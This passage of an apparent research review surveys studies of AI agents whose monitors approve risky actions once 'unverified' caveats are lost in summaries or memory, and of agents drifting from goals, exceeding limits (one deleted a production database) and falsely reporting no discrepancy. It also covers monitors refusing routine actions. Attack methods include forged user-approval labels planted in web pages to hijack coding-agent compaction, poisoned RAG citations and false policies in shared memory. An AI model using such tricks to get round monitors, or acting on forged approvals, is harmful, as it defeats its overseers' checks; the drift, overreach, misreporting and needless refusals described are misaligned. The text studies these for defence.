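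The gap between the tag and the bare claim also exaggerates the bare claim's effect on Qwen2.5-14B. That monitor approved 75% of the risky actions when the note contained no claim. The tag lowered this to 9%, and the bare claim raised it to 98%, an increase of only 22 points. The comparison with no claim is probably a better measure of what a dishonest supplier could gain from an unsupported claim. That gain was 36 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 59 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

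The caveat also made monitors refuse requests that they should have approved. When the tag was visible, Llama-3.1-8B's approval of the 16 routine actions fell from 70% to 40%. The word "unverified" seems to have made the model more cautious in general, whether or not the action needed authorisation.

### Losing the tag and losing the source

The marker-lost note omits both the tag and the statement that a planning agent made the claim, so the main test can't separate their effects. Hu varied the marker's wording in a further test on three monitors. One version contained only the statement that the requester had reported the authorisation, which gives a source but no verification status.

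| What the note adds to the claim | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| "Requester-reported" | 19% | 67% | 87% |
| "Unverified" | 5% | 49% | 16% |
| An explicit warning | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Naming a source was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B refuse most of the risky actions, but it had little effect on Qwen2.5-14B. (The figure of 16% differs from the 9% in the main test because Hu used a compressed version of the model here.)

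In another part of the study, Hu removed the tag but kept the source. This test added notes about a supervisor's approval to 754 harmful prompts from WildGuard and 250 unsafe tool calls from ATBench, two existing safety benchmarks. Across nine open-weight monitors, removing the tag raised average approval from 22.5% to 29.8% on WildGuard and from 62.9% to 73.5% on ATBench. These increases of 7 and 11 points are much smaller than the largest effects in the main test, but many of the requests are plainly harmful, so the monitors could refuse them for reasons unrelated to authorisation.

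In the bank-account run, the agent's notes named a source ("according to the supplier") but had no tag. Hu's results suggest that if the summary had kept those words, a payment step using a model like Llama-3.1-8B might have stopped, while one using a model like Qwen2.5-14B would probably have paid.

### How often models drop the caveat by themselves

To see whether ordinary processing produces such notes, Hu had five small models write 60 summaries of marked claims and five compress marked claims into 250 memory notes. Nobody attacked the models or told them to remove anything. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 independently labelled each text without knowing which model had written it. They agreed on 93% of the summaries and 93% of the memory notes.

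The summarisers stated the authorisation as plain fact in 10–13% of summaries. Most of these came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, which lost the caveat in five to seven of its 12 summaries. Mistral-7B lost it in one, and the other three models never did.

Memory compression was much worse:

| Model compressing the note | Notes that lost the caveat's meaning |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36% |
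| Qwen2.5-14B | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% |

Llama-3.1-8B dropped the caveat from none of its summaries but from 90% of its memory notes. The loss therefore depends heavily on the task, and perhaps on how short the output has to be. A company that tested its model only on summaries could wrongly conclude that it was safe to use for memory.

These rates also depend on which model judges the summaries. GPT-4o-mini, which Hu tried first, counted 75% of them as laundered, about six times the rate that the two stronger models found. Hu had no human labels to check the models' labels against.

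### The whole pipeline

Hu then connected the components, passing a planner's marked claim to a summariser (Qwen2.5-1.5B), then to a memory compressor (Qwen2.5-7B), and finally to one of three monitors.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, marker intact | Risky actions approved after the pipeline | Safe actions refused, marker intact | Safe actions refused after the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
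| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

Judged by how many legitimate requests got through, the pipeline improved matters. A team that measured only this would have no reason to investigate.

Since Qwen2.5-1.5B was the worst of the summarisers, Hu repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B. The wording of the caveat survived in 98% of cases, up from 59%. Approval of risky actions fell only from 58% to 48% with one monitor and from 53% to 43% with the other, although both had approved at most 4% with the original marker in place. The summaries typically began by stating that the action was authorised and within policy, and added at the end that verification was not available. The monitors no longer treated the caveat as a condition on the claim, so an automatic check that searched each note for words such as "unverified"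 would pass many notes that mislead the monitor.

The details of the first pipeline support this explanation. Of the 40 risky notes, 15 lost the caveat's wording, but 11 of those also lost the claim of authorisation. Only four kept the claim and lost all trace of the caveat, which is what "laundering" most naturally suggests. Some of the caveat's wording survived in the other 25 notes, and Hu's figures imply that the monitors approved roughly 79%, 63% and 50% of the actions based on them. Most of the risky approvals therefore came from notes that still contained the caveat in some form. These notes count as verification-status laundering because Hu's definition includes caveats that become detached from their claims, but restoring missing words would not fix them.

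Some of the approvals may also reflect lenient monitors. Qwen2.5-14B approved 57% of the risky actions after the pipeline, less than the 75% it approved in the first test when given no claim. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups differ. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B approved 50% of marked claims in the first test but only 4% before the pipeline.

### Memory products, and a role that had expired

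Hu's components were built for the experiment, whereas Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that developers can install. Both turn conversations into short stored "facts". Kwon gave them five phrasings of a casual, hedged remark that a colleague called Alice had become an administrator, and both products stored every one as a plain, dated fact. A store that kept each turn word for word preserved the hedge. Changing mem0's fact-extraction model made little difference, as each of the four models Kwon tried removed the hedge in at least four of the five phrasings.

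Zep, a product that stores facts as a graph and updates them over time, did better with one kind of hedge. When the remark said that someone was "probably" an administrator, Zep never recorded the claim as a flat fact in 12 cases. It recorded the claim as a flat fact in 11 of 12 cases where the remark was a rumour, and in all 12 where the remark attributed the claim to someone.

An agent then used the stored memory to decide whether to grant Alice access to various resources. To find out what the agent responded to, Kwon bypassed the store and gave five models the same false claim about Alice's role in different wordings. When the claim was a plain statement, the models granted 81% of requests, which was every request that the false role would have allowed. Attributing the claim to a user made little or no difference on four models but lowered the rate to 47% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding the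 word "probably" lowered the rate to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model.

Four of the five models granted access as readily when Alice was described as "reportedly" an administrator as when she was described as one without the caveat. Kwon examined the written reasoning for 19 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's grants, and in 18 of them the reasoning acknowledged the problem, for example by stating that the role came from memory and not from a verified source.

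Together with Hu's test of the marker's wording, this changes the diagnosis of the bank-account run, where the summary's mistake had seemed to be dropping "according to the supplier". Those words identify a source but express no doubt about the claim. A payment step that behaved like most of Kwon's models would have paid even if the summary had kept them. Notes that said "finance has probably approved the account, but nobody has checked" would have given the summariser a more useful caveat to preserve.

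Kwon also tested a case without an attacker. Alice really was an administrator early in a long conversation but later lost the role. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their records, and the agent wrongly granted none of the 16 requests per product. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products kept the old role in all four sessions, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

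This shows that the harm can occur without an attacker, but it is weaker evidence that rewriting caused it. The agent couldn't have known that Alice's role had changed, and a perfect transcript would also have described her as an administrator. Kwon reports no result for the word-for-word store in this test, so the results can't separate the effect of a lost hedge from that of an outdated fact.

Even in the test with the planted remark, preserving the hedge helped only Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made no wrong grants when it read the original wording. The other four models granted as much access as they did when they read the rewritten fact, apparently because they missed the casual hedge. More capable models may be better at this. GPT-5.4, which Kwon added later, ignored claims qualified with words like "probably" or "might" and acted on only 5% of requests when the claim was hearsay.

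### Forged approvals in coding agents

Dabirsiaghi's compaction laundering requires an attacker. Each message in a coding agent's history has a type that records whether it came from the user, the model or a tool. To prepare the history for summarising, some harnesses join the messages into one string and put a plain-text label before each. An attacker who controls a web page or file that the agent reads can insert a fake user label followed by an approval of some command. In the joined string, the forged line looks exactly like one the user typed, so the summariser, working as intended, records the approval among the user's instructions.

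Dabirsiaghi tested this on nine coding agents, using each agent's real summary prompt and its method of preparing the history. He ran 15 trials per agent, five with each of three frontier models.

| How the agent prepares its history | Coding agent | Forged approval recorded as the user's own |
|---|---|---|
| One string with text labels | pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 each |
| One string with text labels | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
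| One string with text labels | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Separate, typed messages | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

The four agents with no laundering send the summariser a list of messages, each with its type in a separate field. The harness fills in this field and text inside a message cannot change it, so an imitation label in a web page remains part of a tool's output. The planted command often did reach these agents' summaries, but it was attributed to a document, and some summaries flagged it as a possible attack. The attacker's text had entered memory but had not gained the user's authority, which is what would make it dangerous. Finding no laundering in fifteen trials per agent is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 18% for a single agent, or 5% for the four together if they behave alike.

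Other results also suggest that the harness is the cause. On pi, the approval was attributed to the user in 87% of cases with the imitation label and in 6% without it. In a larger test with 72 trials each, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu produced rates between 67% and 69% on pi. Those rates are lower than pi's 100% rate in the comparison of nine agents, so the exact percentages depend on the test material.

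An agent does not always act on a false approval in its memory. Dabirsiaghi varied the length of the history given to pi. The approval reached the summary every time, even with about 908,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), which was close to the model's limit. With a history of up to 26,000 tokens, the agent then ran the attacker's command in five of five trials. With 112,000 or 263,000 tokens, it did so in two of five. Dabirsiaghi also tested a real approval from the user at 26,000 and 263,000 tokens, and the results were the same as for the false one. So the agent was more cautious about the command when the approval was one line among many, and not because it had detected the forgery.

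The most realistic test ran the actual pi program end to end. The agent fetched a setup guide poisoned with a forged line, examined the script the guide recommended and refused to run it. The user then triggered compaction and asked what to do next. The agent ran the script in three of six sessions, and in none of five when the guide lacked the forged line. This difference is weak statistical evidence by itself, because if the line had no effect, all three cases would still fall in the poisoned group about 12% of the time. The summaries are more convincing. One kept the agent's security concerns about the script but added that the user had now approved it.

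The agent's earlier refusal was the main protection. In a separate test, Dabirsiaghi placed a thorough, sceptical review of the script in the history along with forged material. The agent ran the command in only one of 40 trials, because the review nearly always survived in the summary. In live tests, the agent never ran a script that would have stolen credentials, even when it believed the user had approved it. All the tests that reached execution used OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5 refused to write the summary in 10 of 18 trials.

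Keeping messages typed might not have prevented the bank-account run. Dabirsiaghi measured whether planted text became an instruction from the user. An agent could pass that test and still write a summary that drops the attribution from a supplier's claim.

### Citations to a source that did not supply the answer

*CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) tested citation laundering in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers a question using documents retrieved by a search and cites them. Each question came with three documents, two of which were genuine and contained evidence for the correct answer. The attacker rewrote the third so that the model would give a chosen wrong answer and cite one of the genuine documents for it.

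Guo tried this on six small open-weight models. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model used to develop the attack, the main version raised the rate of the chosen wrong answer from 1% to 68% over 100 questions. Only 13% of the answers also cited the intended document, so misleading the model about the facts was much easier than controlling its citations. Across all six models and two sets of questions, the main version succeeded fully in 0% to 64% of cases. A model that rarely gave citations was almost immune. Gemma-4-E4B, the most vulnerable, reached 84% under a different version that openly told it what to cite.

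A conventional citation check compares the claim with the document cited. It can find that the document doesn't support the claim, but not where the claim came from. Guo therefore removes each document in turn and measures how much the model's answer changes. Let p be the model's probabilities for different answers with all the documents present, and p₋ᵢ the probabilities without document i. The influence of document i is

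Δᵢ = KL(p ‖ p₋ᵢ)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero if they are identical. Guo then compares the most influential document with the one cited:

gap = max Δᵢ − Δ(cited)

If removing the attacker's document changes the answer by 4 units and removing the cited one changes it by 0.1, the gap is 3.9, which shows that the model relied mainly on a document it did not cite. If the cited document had the most influence, the gap is zero.

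The attacker's document had the most influence in only five of the 13 successful cases on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so the stricter success rate is 5%. In seven cases the cited document had the most influence, and Guo regards these citations as honest. That seems generous. The cited document may have shaped other parts of the reply, but a reader who looked it up would find no evidence for the wrong answer. The 13% rate is therefore a better estimate of how often the attack would mislead a reader, while 5% is a better estimate of how often it fully separated the citation from the answer's origin.

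Guo states in the abstract that the attacker's document drove the answer "in every measured case". The table behind this claim omits the main attack and measures only how far removing a document lowers the probability of the wrong answer.

Citations were unreliable even without an attack. Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited the second document in 25% of its answers and the first in 6%. When Guo swapped the documents' labels, the model's citations tended to follow the label rather than the content. None of these systems were agents, but an agent that saved such an answer to memory would save the misleading citation with it, and might rely on the claim in a later step because it had a citation.

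### Tool results that are false from the start

In all of these studies, a claim gains credit it should not have. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, studied a simpler problem, in which a tool gives the agent false information. They built a program that intercepts an agent's tool results and replaces some of them. The agents had to judge whether 150 claims were true, using ten retrieved passages for each. The researchers measured how often a definite verdict was wrong and called this the "drift rate", which is unrelated to goal drift.

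| False passages out of ten | Wrong verdicts, average of five agents |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9% |
| One | 40.2% |
| Three | 55.8% |
| Five | 57.9% |

A single false passage caused most of the harm. Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents more often (55%) than formal passages full of citations (42%) or informal rumours (37%).

The passages in this experiment were already false when they arrived, so no caveats were lost and the rates do not estimate laundering. Laundering and false passages are both worse problems when a model takes plain statements at face value.

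Zhan and colleagues also gave the agents pairs of claims that differed only in whether the wording was hedged or confident. The agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims with a hedge and 6.8% of the same claims without one. Hedging made little difference for false claims, which the agents got wrong 43.1% of the time with a hedge and 45.7% without. Judging by the percentages, each group had only about 15 claims per model, so the difference for true claims may come from a handful of verdicts. But if the effect is real, a team that adjusted its agent to accept more true claims, or to refuse fewer safe requests as in Hu's test, could end up with a summariser that drops caveats.

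The five models in that study date from 2024 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) ran a similar test on nine models, including newer ones. The agents queried a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the links between them) that an attacker had altered. In the two main scenarios, the researchers asked directly whether something was true, and the agents trusted the false data in all 539 valid trials. With a more open-ended prompt, the rate fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6.9% for GPT-5-mini, but only to 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The payment step in the purchasing system also depends on a direct question, whether finance has approved the account, so the 100% rate may be closer to its situation.

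### What newer models might change

No known test measures accidental caveat loss on the latest frontier models. The newest models Kwon tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Hu used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 only to label other models' output. Dabirsiaghi tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but only under attack.

Newer models would not necessarily make laundering less harmful. They may well keep more caveats, since Hu's smallest summariser lost by far the most. But they may also respond more strongly to caveats, as GPT-5.4 did, so each lost caveat would matter more. The rate of extra wrong approvals is roughly the share of caveats lost multiplied by the status-loss effect. If a system loses 90% of caveats and its monitor barely responds to them, with an effect of 7 points, it would wrongly approve about six more risky actions in every hundred. If a system loses only 10% but the effect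 on its monitor is 90 points, it would wrongly approve nine more. The second system would still be safer overall, because its monitor would correctly refuse most risky actions whose caveat survived.

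## How far agents drift from their goals, and what causes it

Researchers can test evidence laundering with short texts because a claim can lose its caveat in a single handoff. Goal drift takes longer to test because researchers have to follow an agent through many steps and judge whether it is still doing its original job. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* adds that drift emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible at the time. The main experiments therefore use artificial tasks in which every choice serves either the assigned goal or a rival one.

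### A stock-trading task and two scores

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put a language model in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. Each step represents one quarter, in which the agent receives new prices and uses tools to buy and sell stocks. Its instructions contain a system goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. A competing goal, such as maximising profit, requires different stocks, so the researchers can measure drift from the agent's trades without relying on what it says about its aims.

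They tried to cause drift in two ways, separately and together:

- **Adversarial pressure:** the agent receives news of successful competitors, emails from unhappy stakeholders and distracting technical questions. None of these messages directly tells it to change its goal.
- **Goal switching:** the instructions tell the agent to pursue the competing goal for a while as a means to the system goal, for example to make profits until the fund reaches a certain size. The agent then has to notice that it has reached the threshold and return to cutting emissions.

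Each test run has a matching baseline run, in which the agent starts with no stocks and nobody puts pressure on it. The score for drift through actions compares what the agent buys in the two runs. If φ is the amount invested in stocks that suit the system goal, divided by all the money available to invest, then

GD(actions) = φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if this is negative

The score for drift through inaction concerns what the agent fails to sell after a switch of goals. If ψ is the share of the final portfolio that remains in stocks suited to the temporary goal, then

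GD(inaction) = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline), or 0 if this is negative

Suppose that in the baseline run an agent puts 80% of its money into low-emission stocks and ends with 5% of its portfolio in high-emission ones. In the test run it has $10 million to invest after the switch and puts $6 million into low-emission stocks, so its score for actions is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. It ends with a $20 million portfolio, with $7 million still in high-emission stocks, so its score for inaction is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.3. The maximum for each score is 1.

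Money the agent leaves unspent also raises the score for actions, because its instructions are to invest. The score therefore doesn't show whether an agent has a new goal or has stopped working properly.

### What the older models did

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. All four drifted when they were under pressure and their instructions simply stated the goal. Their drift scores for actions were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was to make profits. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. The drift nearly disappeared when the instructions also told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other one.

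Goal switching was harder, even with these stronger instructions:

| Model | Drift after a switch of goals, without pressure |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Very little, even after 64 steps (over 90,000 tokens) on the temporary goal |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Almost none through actions, but increasing drift through inaction |
| GPT-4o | Increased with the time spent on the temporary goal |
| GPT-4o mini | Substantial after only 16 steps |

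These results suggest that drift doesn't need an attacker, because nobody was trying to influence the agents. The temporary goal came from the agent's own instructions and was a legitimate part of the job, much as clearing invoices was in the backlog run. The two cases differ in that the purchasing agent was never told to put the backlog first, even temporarily.

An agent might also fail to switch back because it didn't notice the threshold. At the end of the runs that combined switching with pressure, the researchers asked the agents what their goal was. GPT-4o mini usually named something close to the competing goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. This suggests that GPT-4o mini had lost track of its original goal, at least when it was also under pressure.

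Drift scores for inaction were consistently higher than those for actions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought the right stocks after the switch but kept many of the wrong ones. The purchasing agent also drifted by omission when it stopped checking suppliers. A company that reviewed only the payments the agent made could miss this kind of drift.

### Why the agents drifted

Agents may drift because the original instruction gets further away as the context grows. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than in the real runs, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for inaction, so length alone does not explain most of the drift.

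The researchers favour a second explanation, pattern-matching, in which the agent continues the behaviour it sees in its own history. They replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings and found that drift scores rose with the number of such replies. However, an agent that copies random strings can't call its tools, so it scores as fully drifted without pursuing any rival goal. The test shows that models copy what is in their context, but it doesn't show that copying caused the original shift from emissions to profit. Most correlations between this test and the original drift were also not statistically significant.

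A third test swapped the agents' histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a run that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had started. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never drifted through actions after its own goal-switching runs, but it did when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences weren't significant either. The tests support the claim that the content of an agent's history matters more than its length, but not the researchers' stronger claim that pattern-matching is the primary mechanism of drift.

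They also advise against using their task to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already found it too easy.

### Newer models, and drift taken over from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading test with models from 2025. They scored the agent's current portfolio, so that an agent could recover after a mistake:

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned holdings − misaligned holdings) / total budget

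An agent with 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones would score 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

After 30 steps of pressure, every newer model still had a score of about zero. Only GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison, drifted. They then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps, and let each continue for ten more. The results were much worse:

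| Model | After taking over the drifted run |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Consistently returned to the assigned goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning | Usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning | Continued the drift, generally adding to it |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift, generally adding to it |

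When the inherited history included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but, like the older models, didn't sell the old stocks.

This could easily happen in practice. If the purchasing company replaced its agent's model halfway through the backlog, the new model's history would contain hundreds of invoices processed without supplier checks. The new model might keep skipping the checks, even if it would have done them all when starting from the first invoice. Testing it with an empty history would not reveal the problem.

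Some apparent drift may come from agents interpreting unclear instructions differently than intended. GPT-5-mini drifted when the instructions didn't say that the budget included stocks it already held, and stopped drifting when Menon and colleagues made this explicit.

A model that obeys its system prompt can still drift from its goal. In another test, a user message contradicted the assigned goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B was the next most obedient, although it had readily adopted GPT-4o mini's drift. Several models that drifted less than Qwen3-235B usually obeyed the user instead. A company therefore couldn't rely on this kind of test to choose a model for long runs.

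The takeover results under pressure come from a single GPT-4o mini run, which each model continued with ten different random seeds. In a second environment, agents managing a hospital queue were told to put insured patients first, but faced pressure from messages and patient deaths to put the sickest first. Inheriting a history had quite a different effect there, so the stock-trading rates may not apply elsewhere. A drift score also measures departure from an instruction, not harm. In the hospital task, an agent that came to favour the sickest patients would score badly, though many people would prefer its conduct.

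### Losing the goal or losing what it refers to

Two agents with the same drift score may have gone wrong in different ways. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) separates commitment drift, in which the agent's intention disappears from later contexts, from binding drift, in which the intention remains but the agent connects it to the wrong object. The backlog run is commitment drift, because the agent no longer means to check suppliers. In binding drift, it would still mean to check but might treat finance's confirmation of one supplier as covering another. For binding drift, the paper proposes restating each goal in the prompt at every turn, next to the things it refers to. Commitment drift can occur even when the context is short and the goal is prominent, so the paper proposes storing the agent's plan outside the model and having program code carry it out.

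Arjmandi's experiment supports this distinction only weakly. The agents played simple video games while ordinary program code stored their plans. When Arjmandi removed the stored plan, the rate at which agents departed from it rose from 0% to 100% in the two of three runs where the measure was defined. But the program had calculated that plan without showing it to the model, so the model could have followed it only by working out the same plan independently. This made a very high rate almost inevitable. Binding errors did not appear in any version, because the code continued to check which object each action affected. No agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs.

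### Objective drift within four turns

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, some of them newer, on a much wider range of jobs. It used 1,072 scenarios, 67 for each of 16 kinds of failure. One kind is objective drift, in which the agent gradually reinterprets, weakens or replaces its original goal. GPT-5.4 generated most of the scenarios, played an attacker who puts pressure on the agent, and was the main judge of whether each run was safe. Each run lasted at most four turns.

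GPT-5.4 judged 67.7% of the objective-drift runs unsafe. With Llama-4-Maverick as the judge, the unsafe rate was 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, under 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1, and between 60% and 100% for the other nine models.

These figures don't show how often agents drift by themselves, because the attacker pushes for a change in every scenario. In one example, an agent must recommend low-cost headsets that meet an office's requirements. In the first message, the attacker argues that reliability and professional appearance matter more, and asks for a premium brand as the main recommendation. DeepSeek-V3.2 agrees immediately, without checking the original request. Cisco would call this goal hijacking, since a user introduced the new direction.

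Jia and colleagues also analysed 170 unsafe runs in detail, including 13 cases of objective drift. In eight of the 13, the first unsafe action came in the first or second turn. Runs last at most four turns, so this is not far from what one would expect if the first unsafe action were equally likely at any point. Thirteen cases is also a tiny sample, given that the main test included 1,608 objective-drift runs (67 scenarios, two versions of the instructions and 12 models) and GPT-5.4 judged about 1,090 of them unsafe.

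The coding is useful for finding what triggered the unsafe action and which safer action the agent could have taken. It is less useful as an explanation, because it gives objective drift as the main cause in all 13 cases, which only repeats the name of the category. Coding four-turn runs also can't show how an agent drifts from its goal over several hundred steps.

In a more informative follow-up test, the researchers ran 180 scenarios on five models with limits of four and ten turns. For objective drift, the rate of unsafe runs was 62.9% under both limits. For long-horizon instability, where small errors build up over a task, it rose from 62.9% to 80.0% with the longer limit. The percentages imply only 35 scenarios in each group, but they suggest that what the researchers call objective drift is mostly a quick response to pressure. The labels are also uncertain, since human annotators agreed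 with GPT-5.4's verdict in 78% of comparisons and with each other on 80% of runs.

Misleading context, the study's worst category with a rate of 77.9%, is closer to evidence laundering. In one run, an agent reviewed a building permit whose summary listed every inspection as passed. The agent opened the source records, which showed that the fire-safety inspection was still pending, but wrote that it had found no discrepancy. When the attacker relied on this note, the agent closed the permit. The false claim now looked verified, and it gave the agent a reason to ignore its instructions.

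### A false policy in shared memory

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) connect laundering and drift more directly, in an attack they call semantic norm drift. An attacker uploads a document written like a company policy to a memory that several agents share. The memory doesn't record where the document came from, so agents in later sessions retrieve it as trusted guidance and change their behavior to match. The researchers call this sequence the Trust Laundering Chain.

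The researchers built a system of three agents that gather data, analyse it and write a report. Its memory contained 90 genuine policy documents. They added false policies one at a time, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. These policies led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that real rules prohibited. The researchers ran the system with and without each false policy and measured the difference in how often the identifiers appeared.

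In five of the 70 cases, the agents included the identifiers even without the false policy, so it made no difference. In the other 65, the false policy raised the rate at which agents included them by an average of 69 percentage points on the main model, gpt-oss-20b, and by 51 to 64 points on four others. In 59 of those 65 cases, gpt-oss-20b cited the false policy as its authority in its reasoning.

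The agents were still trying to write reports that followed company policy, but they had false evidence about what the policy was. Their goal therefore did not clearly drift, despite the attack's name. But someone who saw only the reports would notice that the agents used to protect identifiers and then stopped.

The change was also fast. The researchers followed 14 of the most effective documents over 20 sessions with four models. By the fifth session, the rate of outputs without a prohibited identifier had fallen to 19% of its starting value, and it was still 19% after 20 sessions. Without a false policy, this rate rose slightly on average, even as the agents' own reports accumulated in memory. Longer use did not cause drift by itself in this system, except perhaps in six of the 56 combinations of document and model, where identifiers became more common even without the attack.

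### Whether investigators would blame the model

A company that found identifiers in its reports might conclude that the model was at fault and retrain it, leaving the false policy in memory. Ahad and colleagues call this the Misattribution Gap. They applied three automated methods for explaining failures to 64 cases in which a false policy had caused harm. Their abstract states that the attribution system "confidently blamed the model" in every case, but their results show this for only one of the three methods:

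| Method | Blamed the model | Blamed memory | Answered "memory ambiguous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log correlation | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Log counterfactual | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention to the agent's reasoning | 0 | 0 | 64 |

Of the 192 verdicts, 96 blamed the model. The researchers argue that a company with an ambiguous verdict would retrain the model by default, but a verdict that mentions memory could just as well lead someone to check the memory.

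The design also can't show whether any of the methods can distinguish failures caused by bad memory from those caused by a bad model. Bad memory caused all 64 failures, so a method that always named memory as the cause would have scored 100%. A fair test would include failures caused by the model.

The reported p-value, 5.21 × 10⁻²², adds little. It equals 0.465⁶⁴, the chance that a method with 53.5% accuracy would be wrong 64 times in a row. The 53.5% comes from earlier work on a different task, identifying which agent caused a failure and when. The calculation also assumes that the 64 cases are independent. Ahad and colleagues describe them in one place as 25, 14 and 25 cases from three sets of experiments, so some of the false policies may appear more than once.

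The researchers also offer a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model, but it holds only if the auditor ignores the contents of memory. An auditor could run the same model with an empty memory and see whether the identifiers disappeared. The researchers' diagnostic tool does something similar. It removes one document at a time and reruns the system, and it found the false policy in 21 of 24 usable cases. An investigator could also have read the reasoning in which gpt-oss-20b cited the document.

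The results therefore support a narrower warning that investigators who look only at an agent's behaviour may mistake laundering for a fault in the model or for goal drift. At least one automated method consistently makes this mistake.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

To classify a real incident as goal drift, an investigator would need to know what the agent's goal was, that the agent followed it at first, when its behaviour changed, and that nobody had told it to change. The investigator could not learn any of this from the damage alone.

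Cisco's classification of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face includes reward hacking, which implies that OpenAI's agents were pursuing a measure of success rather than the purpose behind it. If this is right, the agents attacked in pursuit of a goal they still had, so specification gaming describes the attack better than drift does.

Gaming and drift can still overlap. An agent may start by doing a task as intended, find it difficult, and only later turn to improving its score. It would be gaming by the end of the run, but the change along the way would fit the definition of drift. A single label for a whole incident would also hide any differences in why each agent went wrong. One agent might begin gaming a measure, and others might copy it after reading its messages, much as the newer models copied GPT-4o mini.

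An agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025 is also hard to classify. It would count as drift if the agent had followed the code freeze for some time and gradually stopped, but not if the agent made one bad decision.

There is more field evidence about memory, but it concerns deliberate attacks. Ahad and colleagues cite a Microsoft investigation that, over 60 days, identified 31 companies in 14 industries poisoning the memory of AI assistants. Depending on what the planted text did, these cases might fall under OWASP's categories for memory poisoning or goal hijack, but none is evidence of unprompted drift. Ahad and colleagues later describe the same 31 companies as repeatedly retraining a model while the attack continues. This contradicts their earlier description of the companies as the attackers, so the figure is not evidence that any company has fallen into the Misattribution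 Gap.

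## Whether STRIDE analyses find these failures in practice

The experiments show that agents launder evidence and drift from their goals, but they don't show whether a security team using STRIDE would foresee either failure. Most writers who think it wouldn't base their view on the definitions of STRIDE's six categories. Two studies from 2026 report counts: one tested an automated form of STRIDE on a payment system, and the other scored 16 AI security frameworks but did not include STRIDE.

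### An automated STRIDE analysis of a payment protocol

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's scheme for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The user, or an agent acting within limits the user has approved, signs "mandates" that state what the agent may buy and for how much. The signatures protect a mandate once it exists, but not the product descriptions, tool results and messages that led the agent to write it.

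The researchers used the layered MAESTRO scheme to catalogue 48 threats to AP2. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five ways of deploying the protocol. Each run received a description of AP2's roles, signed documents, security properties and stages, but no terms or examples from the catalogue. The five runs produced 124 threat scenarios.

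Another model, GPT-5.5, compared each catalogue threat with all 124 scenarios. A full match had to cover the affected component, the failure, its effect and the relevant deployment conditions. A partial match covered the core failure and its effect but missed or generalised some detail specific to AP2.

| Family of threats | Full match | Partial match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation (the mandate differs from what the user wanted) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
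| Authority spoofing | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Supply chain and roots of trust | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| State binding (such as reuse of an old mandate) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Accountability failures | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| All | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

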